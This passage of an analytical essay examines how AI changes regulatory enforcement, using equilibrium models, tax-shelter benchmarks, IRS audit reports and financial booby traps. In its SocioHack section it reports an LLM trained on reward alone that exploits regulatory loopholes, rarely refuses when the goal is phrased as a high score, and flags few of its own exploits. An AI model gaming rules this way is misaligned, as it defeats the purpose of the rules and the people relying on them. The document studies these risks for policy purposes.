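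Jin and colleagues assume that sanctions have an upper limit, as they do when a statute caps fines or a firm can't pay more than it owns. They find three equilibria, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. Under "full compliance", the firm never breaks the rule. Under "harm until recognition", it breaks the rule until the regulator catches it, then stops for good. Under "persistent redesign", it pays the sanction, alters the violation and carries on.

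The solvent plant can illustrate these three outcomes, using hypothetical figures and a formula that do not come from the paper. The plant saves $60,000 a month by exceeding its cap. The fine is $300,000, and a redesign also costs $300,000. If the agency has a chance p of detecting the current version each month, a version lasts 1/p months on average and saves $60,000/p. The first version is already in place, so it is profitable if it saves more than the fine, which requires p below 20 percent. Every later version has to cover both the fine and the redesign, which requires p below 10 percent.

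The table applies these numbers to 100 identical plants over ten years and assumes that a redesign takes no time.

| Monthly chance of detection | Average savings per version | What each company does | Cases for the agency | Months of excess releases, all plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3 million | Redesigns every time | 240 | 12,000 |
| 5% | $1.2 million | Redesigns every time | 600 | 12,000 |
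| 9% | $667,000 | Redesigns every time | 1,080 | 12,000 |
| 12% | $500,000 | Stops after the first fine | 100 | about 830 |
| 25% | $240,000 | Complies from the start | 0 | 0 |

An agency that improves its detection from 2 to 9 percent handles 840 more cases, but the river is no cleaner because the company treats the fine as a running cost. Raising detection another three points, to 12 percent, cuts the releases by 93 percent because redesign is then no longer profitable. Jin and colleagues similarly conclude that AI monitoring can end persistent redesign only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold. Below the threshold, more monitoring can add to the workload without reducing total harm, which they call congestion. Congestion is worst when people have to review each case that the AI flags.

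Congestion is less complete if redesign takes time. If each plant complies for two months while it prepares the next version, plants exceed the cap 96 percent of the time when the chance of detection is 2 percent, and 85 percent of the time when it is 9 percent. More detection therefore helps somewhat below the threshold, but not much for the extra work.

### AI on the company's side

Jin and colleagues also find that the regulator's threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a redesign in the example from $300,000 to $60,000. Each later version then has to cover $360,000 instead of $600,000, so redesign pays until p reaches almost 17 percent. An agency at 12 percent, which had stopped the redesigns, now has 1,440 cases in ten years instead of 100.

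Giving both sides AI can leave the agency worse off even if its own detection improves. An agency whose detection rate rises from 5 to 12 percent with AI would have crossed the old threshold but falls short of the new one. Cheaper redesign can raise the threshold only to 20 percent, because at that detection rate the fine alone wipes out the savings, even if redesign is free. An agency whose rate rises from 9 to 21 percent therefore clears the threshold however good the company's AI is at redesign, unless that AI also makes each version harder to detect.

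The ceiling depends on the fine. Without a fine, redesigning is profitable whenever a version saves more than it costs to create. If each redesign costs $60,000, the agency would have to catch every version within a month to make redesigning unprofitable. Anonymous fraud comes close to this case, because an agency can't fine someone it can't identify. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* extends the same framework to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where there is less doubt about what is illegal and violators constantly adapt.

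The article also argues that effective enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn new patterns of conduct. The table assumes that the agency learns nothing from one version that helps with the next. Suppose instead that it has a 5 percent chance a month of detecting the first version, and a 12 percent chance of detecting any variant once it has seen the first. A redesigned version would then save $500,000 and cost $600,000 in fines and redesign, so the company stops after the first fine. The agency needed to reach 10 percent only against variants of a scheme it had already seen. AI can help detect variants, as the search of car firmware for relatives of Volkswagen's device did, but it can also help the company produce variants that look less alike.

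Violators also redesign their methods in markets far simpler than antitrust. In *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak studied attempts to stop the sale of illegally caught Pacific hake, a critically endangered fish. When inspectors monitored and penalised vendors, the vendors tried to evade the ban through hidden sales and other means. The researchers tracked this with mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers. A vendor who hides fish from inspectors still has to offer it to strangers, so a shopper can find it without knowing in advance how it is hidden. The researchers also studied an information campaign meant to discourage consumers from buying the fish. Any fall in demand makes every method of hiding the fish less profitable, including methods that vendors have yet to invent.

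### A model that found loopholes without looking for them

The redesign model assumes that the company can always produce another version. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They built 32 from real regulations, including US rules on insider trading plans and bankruptcy, by removing the fixes that lawmakers or others had added after people exploited a loophole. Another 20 are invented systems with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the invented systems into fictional worlds.

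The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model. In this method, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The model saw the rules and the scoring system and was told to achieve a high score, but it was not asked to find loopholes. In each of ten rounds, it wrote six plans for a given rule system. A second AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, worked out what actions each plan involved and what they would lead to, then scored the result. When a plan succeeded through a loophole, the training system wrote a fix and added it to the rules for the next round. A plan that broke any existing fix scored zero.

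Liu and colleagues then compared the loopholes with the real fixes, which the model had not seen. They gave three other methods the same number of attempts.

| Method | Real fixes whose loophole the method found | Strategies that matched a real fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty plans at once, without feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of fixes | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
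| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |

The trained model did best on both measures, but the untrained model's result matters as much for regulators. By writing sixty plans, the untrained model found the loopholes behind more than half of the real fixes, and training raised that share by 7.5 percentage points.

The model may have found some of the historical loopholes from memory, since they are public knowledge. In the fictional worlds, where memory of real law should help less, the trained model still found 52 percent of the planted loopholes. But sixty plans generated at once uncovered almost 61 percent, so the advantage of training disappeared. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the invented systems, where weaknesses cluster around the planted loopholes, while real rules have several weak points that interact.

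Counting matches can also make a broad plan look better than it is. In a simulation of airline ticket rules, one plan matched nine of the ten real fixes because it combined several known tricks in a single itinerary. A paragraph that lists many ideas will match many fixes, even if none of the ideas is worked out in detail.

Safeguards that depend on refusal did little. The model often refused when Liu and colleagues asked it directly to find a loophole, but it almost never refused when they asked only for a high score, and its plans still exploited the rules. A manager who wants a way around the solvent cap may therefore not have to ask for one. She can tell the system to cut treatment costs within the permit and reward it for results. When the model reviewed its own plans, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes.

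### Why larger penalties made little difference

Each rule system in SocioHack deducts points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points for a suspended social media account. Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the model found about the same share of the historical loopholes at every penalty level.

This is expected of a loophole, because a plan that stays within the wording of the rules may never get the account suspended, and then it loses nothing however large the deduction is. Likewise, in the redesign example, a company that uses a loophole pays no fine unless a court decides that the arrangement was a violation. Without the fine, only the cost of redesign limits the company, as with the anonymous scammer.

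The experiment doesn't show that large fines fail to deter companies, because the model risked nothing by writing a bad plan. Fines affect the later decision to use a scheme, and SocioHack includes neither that decision nor any chance that a violation goes unnoticed.

### One hundred rounds

Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the historical rule systems.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Plans that complied with all fixes in the last round | Real fixes whose loophole the model found |
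|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| Salary cap of the National Basketball Association | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

The best score, averaged over the five systems, levelled off early, although one system did not peak until round 36 and another until round 50. The model found new loopholes throughout, 219 in all.

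This result can support either side of the argument about saturation. Liu and colleagues stress that the loopholes never ran out. Many of the fixes changed the visible wording but left the mechanism alone, so later plans in the drug patent and credit card systems adapted the same underlying scheme to the new text. They describe discovery and repair as a contest that doesn't settle down. On this reading, new loopholes appear at least as fast as the regulator can close them.

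The other reading is that the regulator was winning. The most valuable loopholes went first, and in four of the five systems, no plan in the last round complied with all the accumulated fixes. A regulator cares about the harm loopholes do, and a hundred loopholes worth a few dollars each do less harm than one worth a million.

The count of 219 makes the first reading look stronger than it is, because some of the new loopholes were old mechanisms in new words. If a scheme and its rewordings count as one, the supply of loopholes may be much smaller, and a regulator who fixed the mechanism would close every version of it.

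The training method weakens the second reading. A plan that breaks a fix earns zero, so if all six plans in a round break one, the model learns nothing about which was better. The search can then stall while valuable loopholes remain. The zeros also don't show whether an honest plan could still comply when up to 58 fixes are in force. A regulator can eliminate loopholes by forbidding ordinary business, which would look like success in this table even though it would not be a success for the economy.

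On balance, the runs support a modest version of the second reading. When a regulator fixes every loophole at once and the business doesn't change, the gains from further search fall, but the runs don't show that they reach zero.

### How far the simulation reaches

The simulated regulator learns of every successful loophole immediately, writes a fix before the next round and enforces all its fixes perfectly, which no real regulator can do. Real drug patent reform has been much slower. The simulation's first fix matched a 2003 US law that limited how many times a patent dispute could delay approval of a cheaper generic drug for 30 months. The next fixes matched a 2013 Supreme Court ruling that exposed brand-name manufacturers to antitrust scrutiny if they paid generic rivals to stay off the market. Later ones resembled proposals that Congress had still not enacted in 2026.

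The simulation moved from one repair to the next within a short training run, but US institutions took ten years. The delay matters because a loophole's value is its monthly savings multiplied by the number of months it lasts. One that saves $60,000 a month is worth $7.2 million if the rule stays unchanged for ten years. If each later loophole saves half as much but also lasts ten years, the company still saves millions from the next few. So we can infer little from the decline in SocioHack's scores about a regulator that repairs slowly.

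The headline figures also depend on Gemini, which decided whether each loophole matched a real fix. Liu and colleagues compared its decisions with human labels on 100 pairs, and they agreed on 93. The first two human annotators agreed on only 83 percent of the pairs, so even people find this hard to judge. In a separate check, human annotators accepted 90 percent of the simulator's readings of plans. The base version of the trained model also could not reliably predict which of two plans the simulator would prefer, which makes it less likely that training merely taught the model the simulator's preferences.

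Four other open models, trained the same way, found 46 to 52 percent of the historical loopholes. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, which might find more. They present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage.

Hemberg, O'Reilly and colleagues simulated a related contest in 2015 and 2016, in which tax schemes and audit rules evolved in response to each other. SocioHack's fixes only accumulate, but an auditor that can change its checks might also drop old ones. A real audit office has limited time. Suppose it can run ten checks on each tax return and drops the oldest whenever it adds a new one. A scheme it closed ten changes ago then works again, so thirty schemes would be enough to keep the office busy forever, even if nobody invented another.

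Cheap AI helps the auditor here, because a system that can run ten checks on a return can probably run thirty. The number of evasion methods was always finite, and old ones became usable again only because the office had to drop the checks that caught them. But an office that keeps every check also has to know which ones still work.

### Detectors that go out of date

A check can become less useful even if nobody changes it. Bhatt and Sharma (2026) studied this in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, using 46,564 Bitcoin transactions that the analytics company Elliptic had labelled as lawful or illicit. The illicit share fell from 14.3 to 5.3 percent over the period the data cover.

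Systems that look for money laundering usually give each transaction a risk score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Bhatt and Sharma trained a simple statistical model on earlier transactions and chose the threshold that would have minimised the error total in those data, counting each missed illicit transaction as 10 or 25 false alarms. They applied this threshold to later transactions and compared the result with a benchmark that reset the threshold using the data it was tested on. The fixed threshold's error total was often nearly twice the benchmark's, or more.

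The model's ranking of transactions was not the main problem. A threshold can go wrong even when the ranking is still good. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, flagging a transaction is worthwhile when its chance of being illicit is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. Suppose a payment pattern meant a 20 percent chance when 14.3 percent of all transactions were illicit. If the pattern is as informative as before, that chance falls to about 8 percent once only 5.3 percent of transactions are illicit. The old system still flags the pattern, although it is no longer worth an investigator's time.

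The benchmark used information that no agency would have had, so frequent recalibration would recover only part of the loss. The illicit share may also have fallen for reasons other than launderers changing their methods to escape detection. The study shows that a detector can become much less useful without anyone redesigning their methods to evade it. A company that studies the detector and redesigns around it can presumably reduce its usefulness further.

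Majumdar and Chavan's result that a defender eventually covers every method depends on repairs lasting, so decay undermines it. Suppose instead that each month an agency finds a working check for 5 percent of the methods it doesn't cover, while 1 percent of its existing checks stop working. The uncovered share of methods then settles at one sixth, where the agency loses checks as fast as it adds them.

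| What AI speeds up tenfold | Methods found per month | Checks lost per month | Methods uncovered in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 1% | 17% |
| Only the agency's search | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Both the search and the decay | 50% | 10% | 17% |

If companies use AI to redesign ten times as fast, the agency's faster search only offsets their speedup. The queueing model of software flaws gave a similar result when attackers and defenders both sped up. In the last row, about 17 of 100 methods stay open, so a company that needs only one still has several to choose from.

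### When new loopholes are worth less

If a constant share of methods stays open, the harm is smaller when those methods are worth little. Suppose the company's first way around the cap is worth $1.2 million after any fine, and each later one is worth 80 percent of the one before. The company keeps redesigning as long as the next version is worth more than it costs to create.

| Cost of a redesign | Versions used | Total value to the company, before redesign costs |
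|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 7 | $4.7 million |
| $30,000 | 17 | $5.9 million |

Cutting the cost of redesign to a tenth more than doubles the number of versions, so the agency has to act more than twice as often, but it raises the versions' total value by only about a quarter. Even if redesign were free and the company could keep making new versions forever, their total value would not exceed $6 million. If every version were worth as much as the first, the total would have no limit and the company would never stop redesigning.

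Whether each new version of a loophole is worth less than the last depends largely on what the repair forces the company to do next. Suppose the agency responds to the company that divided one plant into two on paper by counting two plants with the same owner as one. The company can then put the second half in a cousin's name. It would have to pay a lawyer and perhaps lose some influence over the cousin, but the new version would be worth almost as much as the old. If the agency instead counts all plants that share an outflow pipe as one, the company has to build a second pipe, which may cost more than treating the solvent. This repair closes every paper arrangement at once, because it ties the rule to something the company can't change cheaply.

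The same principle explains why the model could still find so many loopholes after the wording fixes in SocioHack. A fix that bans a phrase or a particular sequence of steps leaves the reward for the underlying scheme in place, and an AI can rephrase a scheme with almost no effort. Removing the reward makes even versions that nobody has thought of yet unprofitable, so the agency doesn't need to find them.

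Closing a loophole can also give the company a new one. If an agency counts two plants as one when they stand within 500 metres of each other, the company has a reason to build them 510 metres apart. Doing so costs more than splitting one plant into two on paper, so the loophole has still shrunk. But an exemption for small plants, added at the same time to protect small businesses, might open a cheaper one.

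The value of loopholes also doesn't shrink if the business keeps changing. The rule systems in SocioHack describe the same airline or credit card market in round 100 as in round 1, but a real company can launch a product the rules didn't anticipate. The first loophole in the new market may be worth as much as the first one in the old market. The agency then has to repair loopholes faster than new markets create them, and legislatures that take ten years to make one repair will have trouble keeping up.

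The falling value of the remaining routes also gives little protection against officials who plan to take over the body that would prosecute them, because a route worth a tenth as much to them as the best one may still be worth taking.

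## Whether a regulator recognises a violation when it examines one

Most of the models so far assume local defence superiority, meaning that once an agency checks for a method, violators no longer gain from using it. This is true of a pollution meter but less certain for the divided plant, because an inspector might read its papers and still approve them by mistake. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* makes the same distinction between detection and recognition for markets in which algorithms set the prices. An agency there might have a record of every price and still not know whether the prices are collusive.

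Weak recognition limits deterrence. If an agency examines every filing but recognises only 40 percent of the violations, a violator's chance of being caught can't rise above 40 percent. To deter a violator who would also lose the gain if caught, the fine has to be at least 1.5 times the gain. If the agency examines half of the filings, the chance is 20 percent and the fine has to be four times the gain. Examining more filings can raise the chance to 40 percent, but no higher.

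### Viable schemes and correct ones

In the United States, a taxpayer whose tax scheme fails in court may still avoid penalties if they disclosed it to the Internal Revenue Service and statutes, regulations or court decisions give it a "reasonable basis". Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, call a scheme that meets this standard "viable" and one that would hold up in court "correct". Many schemes are viable but not correct, and the taxpayers who use them hope to avoid an audit.

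Suppose such a scheme saves a company $1 million and costs $100,000 in legal advice. If the IRS rejects it, the company pays the $1 million it owed, plus interest, and loses the cost of the advice. Leaving interest aside, the scheme is worth trying unless the chance of rejection is above 90 percent. The company has already told the IRS about the scheme, so the outcome depends on whether somebody reads the disclosure and sees that the scheme fails.

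### AI as a reviewer of tax schemes

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether AI models can make this judgement. Their dataset, Shelter Check, contains 36 known US schemes, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. The public descriptions leave out details that a taxpayer would need, so tax law experts spent at least nine hours per scheme reconstructing the steps. Each entry also includes the relevant legal texts, the background facts, the goal and a legal analysis. For each scheme, the researchers wrote one replacement step that makes it certain to fail.

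Three leading reasoning models of 2025 and an older open model, Llama 3.3, were given the real and the broken schemes. The table shows their results when they did not see the legal analysis.

| Model | Real schemes called viable | Real schemes called correct | Broken schemes called viable | Broken schemes called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 35 of 36 | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
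| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 31 | 14 | 0 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 36 | 26 | 31 | 11 |

The reasoning models accepted between a third and more than half of the broken schemes as viable, though an expert would reject them all. If a company has filed such a scheme, an agency that makes this mistake may let it stand. If the agency is searching for loopholes to close, it wastes time on one that doesn't work.

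The zeros in the last column come from how the researchers built the test. In early versions, the models kept assuming extra facts that would make a broken scheme work. The researchers rewrote the broken steps to exclude those facts until none of the three reasoning models called any of them correct. They did not tune the steps for the "viable" question or for Llama. A real filing would not spell out its own flaw so carefully, so the models would probably do worse on one.

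The results for the real schemes are harder to interpret because Blair-Stanek and colleagues did not establish how many of the 36 a court would uphold. The models also received only the passages of law that each scheme relies on, while a court can consider other law.

The legal analysis, which explained why the scheme arguably worked, raised the number of real schemes that Claude classified as correct from 22 to 33 and the number for o3 from 26 to 29. Gemini's number fell from 31 to 27. So a company that files its lawyers' reasoning with its tax return may be able to sway the agency's AI, depending on the model.

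If both sides have the same models, the company can test its drafts on the reviewer before filing. Suppose the agency's AI accepts a third of broken schemes, as o3 did on the "viable" question. If the errors are independent, a company that writes ten broken drafts has a 98 percent chance that at least one would be accepted, and it can file that one. Similar AI helped the agency when both sides were searching for methods, but here it lets the company find the agency's mistakes in private. The agency can make this harder by keeping its reviewing system secret and having people check a random sample of the filings the AI approved.

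### AI as an inventor of tax schemes

Blair-Stanek and colleagues also asked two models from 2024 to write schemes, giving them the legal texts, facts and goals from each Shelter Check entry but none of the steps. An expert graded the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the scheme would work legally and make commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview earned a 3 for 11 of its 36 schemes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a 3 for 7.

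One of o1-preview's working schemes appears to be new. It uses a shared trust fund and a pair of offsetting investments. The researchers found no court decision, IRS document or other source that suggests it, and they think the model is unlikely to have seen it in private tax-planning papers.

The prompts made the models' task much easier. The researchers had already picked out the relevant passages from the hundreds of thousands of pages of US tax law, and had chosen a set of facts for which a scheme was known to exist. A model that starts from a company's accounts would presumably succeed less often.

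The 2025 models then graded a subset of these schemes. Blair-Stanek and colleagues compared their grades with the expert's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two graders rank everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude, which never gave the lowest grade and scored half of the schemes higher than the expert did. On an easier task, comparing a single step with a known answer, an AI grader and a human had reached 0.89. In this test, newer models could not reliably pick out the good schemes that older models had written.

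A poor AI grader hurts both sides, but a company can more easily afford a human grader. About one in three of o1-preview's schemes worked, so a company that pays a lawyer to check them one at a time needs about three checks to find one it can use. At nine hours a check and $1,000 an hour, that costs about $30,000. An agency that checked 10,000 filings the same way would spend $90 million.

### Newer tests

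Newer models are much better at routine tax calculations, but they can still miss an obvious defect. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, gave six models 91 cases that asked how much tax somebody owed. Four of the models came within 10 percent of the right answer in 89 to 97 percent of cases. The researchers then inserted contradictions, such as stating that a married couple files both jointly and separately. The instructions let models decline if they could not determine the answer, but these four declined at most 15 percent of the time. They gave the original answer in 63 to 76 percent of the contradictory cases.

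When Sadowski and Chudziak then asked the same four models only whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions. An agency could therefore gain a lot by asking its AI to look for defects rather than work out the tax. But the planted contradictions were blunt, and a company could ask its own AI the same question to find and remove them.

Other tests suggest that judging a rule's purpose is harder. In the tax scenarios of *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), models had to choose between two readings of an ambiguous rule, and they often inferred that the government wanted the taxpayer to pay less. A reviewer that made the same inference would not recognise the loophole. Even the best model exploited far fewer ambiguities than it could have, so this weakness limits violators as well as regulators. In *TaxPraBen*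 (2026), a benchmark of Chinese tax practice, all models struggled with tasks that required reasoning.

None of these newer tests measures whether a whole scheme would survive in court, and none includes the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how far AI has improved on the Shelter Check results.

### False alarms and the limit of human review

An agency whose AI recognises nearly every violation can still fail to act on most of them if the AI also flags many lawful filings. Suppose an agency receives a million filings, 1,000 of which contain violations. Its detector flags 95 percent of the violations and mistakenly flags 1 percent of the lawful filings. That makes 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9 percent of the flags are correct. False flags outnumber correct ones despite the low error rate because there are 999 lawful filings for every one that contains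 a violation.

Somebody has to sort through the 10,940 flags before the agency can accuse anyone. If each flag takes eight hours, this would take fifty people a year. The table shows what ten people could do, assuming they take the flags in random order and always judge correctly.

| Violations flagged | Lawful filings flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right | Violations that ten reviewers find in a year |
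|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10,940 | 9% | about 190 |
| 100% | 1% | 10,990 | 9% | about 200 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% | 950 |

Making the detector catch every violation adds only about ten cases a year, while cutting its false alarms by 90% lets the same ten people find five times as many violations. Reading the most suspicious filings first would also help, if the detector's scores are good enough to rank them.

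A second AI reviewer could separate many of the violations from the lawful filings flagged by mistake. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 900 violations and 100 lawful filings would still be flagged after both checks, so nine in ten flags would be correct. As with the grant claims, running the same model twice would help much less.

Agencies also need large tests to learn how often a detector raises false alarms. Sadowski and Chudziak's test had 91 lawful cases, and a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate has a 40 percent chance of getting through that many without a mistake. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, an agency would need about 3,000 lawful cases with no false alarm. In Sadowski and Chudziak's test, the extra check lowered the worst-affected model's accuracy on lawful cases by about five percentage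 points, so the model must have wrongly rejected at least 5 percent of them with the check in place. At that rate, a million lawful filings would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

If companies know that reviewers can handle only 190 real cases a year, a violator's chance of being caught is 19 percent rather than 95, and the fine has to be more than four times the gain to deter violations. Buying a better detector without adding reviewers causes the congestion that Jin and colleagues predict for partial investment.

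### Flags that nobody follows up

The IRS has run into this limit, although it has far fewer resources than a regulator would have under the equal-AI argument. *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the agency, describes an AI model that screened 282,884 returns from partnerships with more than $10 million in assets. The model picked out 1,617 of the largest, and officials eventually chose 82 to examine. By the end of 2025 the IRS had closed 36 of these cases, 33 of them with no change to the return.

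A "no change" result can mean that the return was correct, or that the examiner looked at a violation and did not recognise it. The second explanation is plausible for partnerships that own other partnerships in many tiers. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025) notes that the IRS finds it hard to trace transactions through the tiers to the relevant partner.

The no-change rate of 33 in 36 closed examinations is probably too high, because examinations that find nothing tend to close sooner. But even if every open examination ends in an adjustment, 40 percent of the 82 returns will have had no change. The rate for all partnership examinations for the same tax year was 47 percent, so at best the new method would look slightly better than the usual one. The comparison is rough because the 82 are among the largest partnerships.

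TIGTA also found in 2025 that the IRS had no process for checking whether its AI models worked better than the older methods. The models learned from current returns rather than from the results of past examinations. Such a model can learn which returns are unusual, but those returns may be lawful, and the model can miss illegal practices that are common.

In another campaign, the IRS needed little more than subtraction to find discrepancies in partnerships' balance sheets. In 2023 it wrote to 483 partnerships with such discrepancies and asked them to explain. TIGTA reports that 163 never replied and that the IRS rejected the answers of another 182. In April 2024, officials decided not to examine any of these 345 partnerships because their staff had other work and too little time remained before the three-year limit on examining the returns. The IRS had planned to run two rounds of review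 at the same time but had run them one after the other.

The number of AI applications at the IRS has grown while its staff has shrunk. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counts 126 in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. According to GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS lost about 20 percent of its staff in 2025. *Money* reports that the IRS opened 205,000 audits in fiscal year 2025, down from 335,000 in 2024. FedScoop reports that an official told GAO the IRS might shelve a model for flagging returns because it may no longer have the staff to do the audits. Fewer audits also leave the IRS with less data for training the next model.

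A legislature could pay for more reviewers, and according to a study that TIGTA cites, examinations of complex partnerships bring in $20 for every dollar spent. But the agency needs enough people to check everything its AI flags, while a company needs people to check only the few schemes it intends to use.

### Violations that are easy to plant and hard to find

Better AI should reduce false alarms and speed up review. It may not help when extracting the evidence from a file would take more computing power than anyone has.

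For example, anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but finding those two factors from the product takes much longer. With a 1,000-digit number, no ordinary computer could find the factors in any plausible time using known methods, but the person who made the number already knows them. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) shows how a seller of financial products could have a similar advantage.

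In one model, a bank bundles loans into many products and sells them. Each product pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default. The bank knows which types of loan are "lemons", meaning much more likely to default. Buyers can see the loans in every product and know roughly how many lemons to expect, but they don't know which loans are lemons.

Suppose each product contains 100 loans and pays nothing if more than 65 default. An ordinary loan defaults half the time and a lemon always does. If 4 percent of loans are lemons and the bank mixes them at random, a product has about a 0.3 percent chance of paying nothing. If the bank instead puts 40 lemons into each of a small group of products, each of those has an 88 percent chance of paying nothing. Buyers who paid the normal price for them can expect to lose most of their money.

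Arora and colleagues call the rigged group a "booby trap". A buyer with unlimited computing power could find it by checking every possible set of loan types for one that appears too often in some group of products. Random mixing would almost never produce such a pattern, so finding one would be good evidence of rigging. But with 10,000 types of loan, 400 of them lemons, the number of possible sets has more than 700 digits. Arora and colleagues assume that no practical algorithm can tell a carefully rigged collection from a random one.

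The damage can be larger when a bank combines many products into one. In one such structure, the rigged version loses nearly all its value, while the honest version loses almost nothing.

### Why more computing on both sides widens the gap

In the discovery model, equal growth eventually favours the defender because the number of methods is fixed. But here the bank chooses how large and complicated its products are. As a simplified example, suppose hiding a pattern among k types of loan takes k² computing steps and finding it takes 2^k.

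| Steps each side can afford | Most loan types among which the bank can hide a pattern | Most loan types that the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 19 |
| 1 billion | about 31,600 | 29 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 39 |

When both sides get a million times as much computing power, the bank can handle a thousand times as many loan types, but the buyer can handle only 20 more. To check the bank's first structure, with 1,000 types, the buyer would need a 302-digit number of steps. If finding the pattern among k types took k³ steps instead, the buyer would need a billion, which is a thousand times the bank's million but possible.

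The gap widens only while the bank can keep making its products larger. If a rule limited every structure to 39 loan types, a buyer who can run a trillion computing steps could check all of them, and more computing would not help the bank hide anything. This is one reason for a regulator to consider banning structures that nobody can check.

### How far the hardness result reaches

Arora and colleagues assume that the problem is hard for typical products with a randomly placed trap, so their results are less open to the common objection that results like this concern the worst case and that problems in practice may be much easier. But their assumption is unproved, and they say that they chose almost the strongest version consistent with known algorithms. A better algorithm would reduce the damage a bank could do. Their results also describe very large collections of simplified loans, and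 known methods can already find a trap if the bank rigs too many products or packs the lemons too densely.

Loan defaults also provide evidence later. If lemons always default, every loan of a lemon type eventually fails, which almost never happens to an ordinary type with many loans. A buyer can then identify the lemons and count how many the bank put into each product.

Hindsight helps less when good and bad loans behave alike. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, the default rate is between 20 and 80 percent for good types and between 50 and 80 percent for lemons, so half of the good types look like lemons even afterwards. Under a further assumption, they show that buyers there could not locate the trap after the losses. They do not claim that buyers would fail to notice something was wrong.

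A regulator can demand evidence that a buyer can't. The bank had to know which loans were lemons to rig the products, so an agency that obtains that list only has to count the lemons in each product. Messages between the people who built the products, or the logs of the AI that built them, could reveal the plan without any analysis of the products. The search is intractable only for someone who can examine nothing but the products, so the agency's power to demand records may matter more than its computing power.

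Large partnerships resemble the bank's products. They can have many tiers and hundreds of thousands of partners, and each return might look normal on its own. But nobody has shown that real tax schemes are as hard to find as a planted booby trap. A scheme that passes a loss through twenty tiers also has to deliver it to a taxpayer who claims a deduction. If the agency can show that this taxpayer never lost the money, it may not need to trace the loss through the tiers. Such proof doesn't settle cases like the divided plant, where nobody disputes the facts.

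## Rules that move the burden of search

The company and the agency agree on the facts of the divided plant and disagree only about what the permit allows. Lawmakers can change what it allows. They also determine who has to search by deciding what the company must prove, what it must report and whether it may act before the agency agrees. Most defenders can't set such rules, and Mozilla, for example, can't require hackers to submit their exploits for review.

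### Standards that cover unlisted schemes

If the permit lists forbidden arrangements, the agency has to think of each one in advance. Lawmakers could instead let the agency disregard any arrangement whose main purpose is to escape the cap. The agency then wouldn't have to predict that a company would split its plant in two, or that a cousin would later own one half. The company would have to work out whether a court would accept its arrangement.

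Tax law has long contained standards like this. In 1928 an American taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory, set up a company that existed for six days to take shares out of another company at a lower tax rate. In 1935 the Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the wording of the statute but ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose. Later courts developed this reasoning into the economic-substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. A transaction now has to change the taxpayer's economic position meaningfully apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

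Canada has had a general anti-avoidance rule, which denies the benefit of abusive tax arrangements, since 1988. In one case, an investor wanted to use about C$90 million in old losses and other deductions that belonged to a failing company. The company would have lost them if an outsider had acquired legal control, so the investor took effective control by contract while holding too few voting shares for legal control. The company claimed most of the deductions between 2009 and 2012. The Supreme Court of Canada denied them under the general rule in 2023, although no specific provision covered the arrangement.

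A standard can therefore apply to a scheme from its first day. If the divided plant saves $60,000 a month and the agency needs two years to amend the regulation, the company keeps $1.44 million under a rule that lists arrangements. Under a standard, the company may have to give back the full amount, even if the case takes much longer than two years.

The standard doesn't help the agency detect the scheme, and it deters only if the penalty is large enough. The US penalty for failing the economic-substance test is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction. Under the earlier deterrence formula, ignoring interest, a scheme is worth trying unless the chance of losing is above 83 percent at the lower rate or 71 percent at the higher one.

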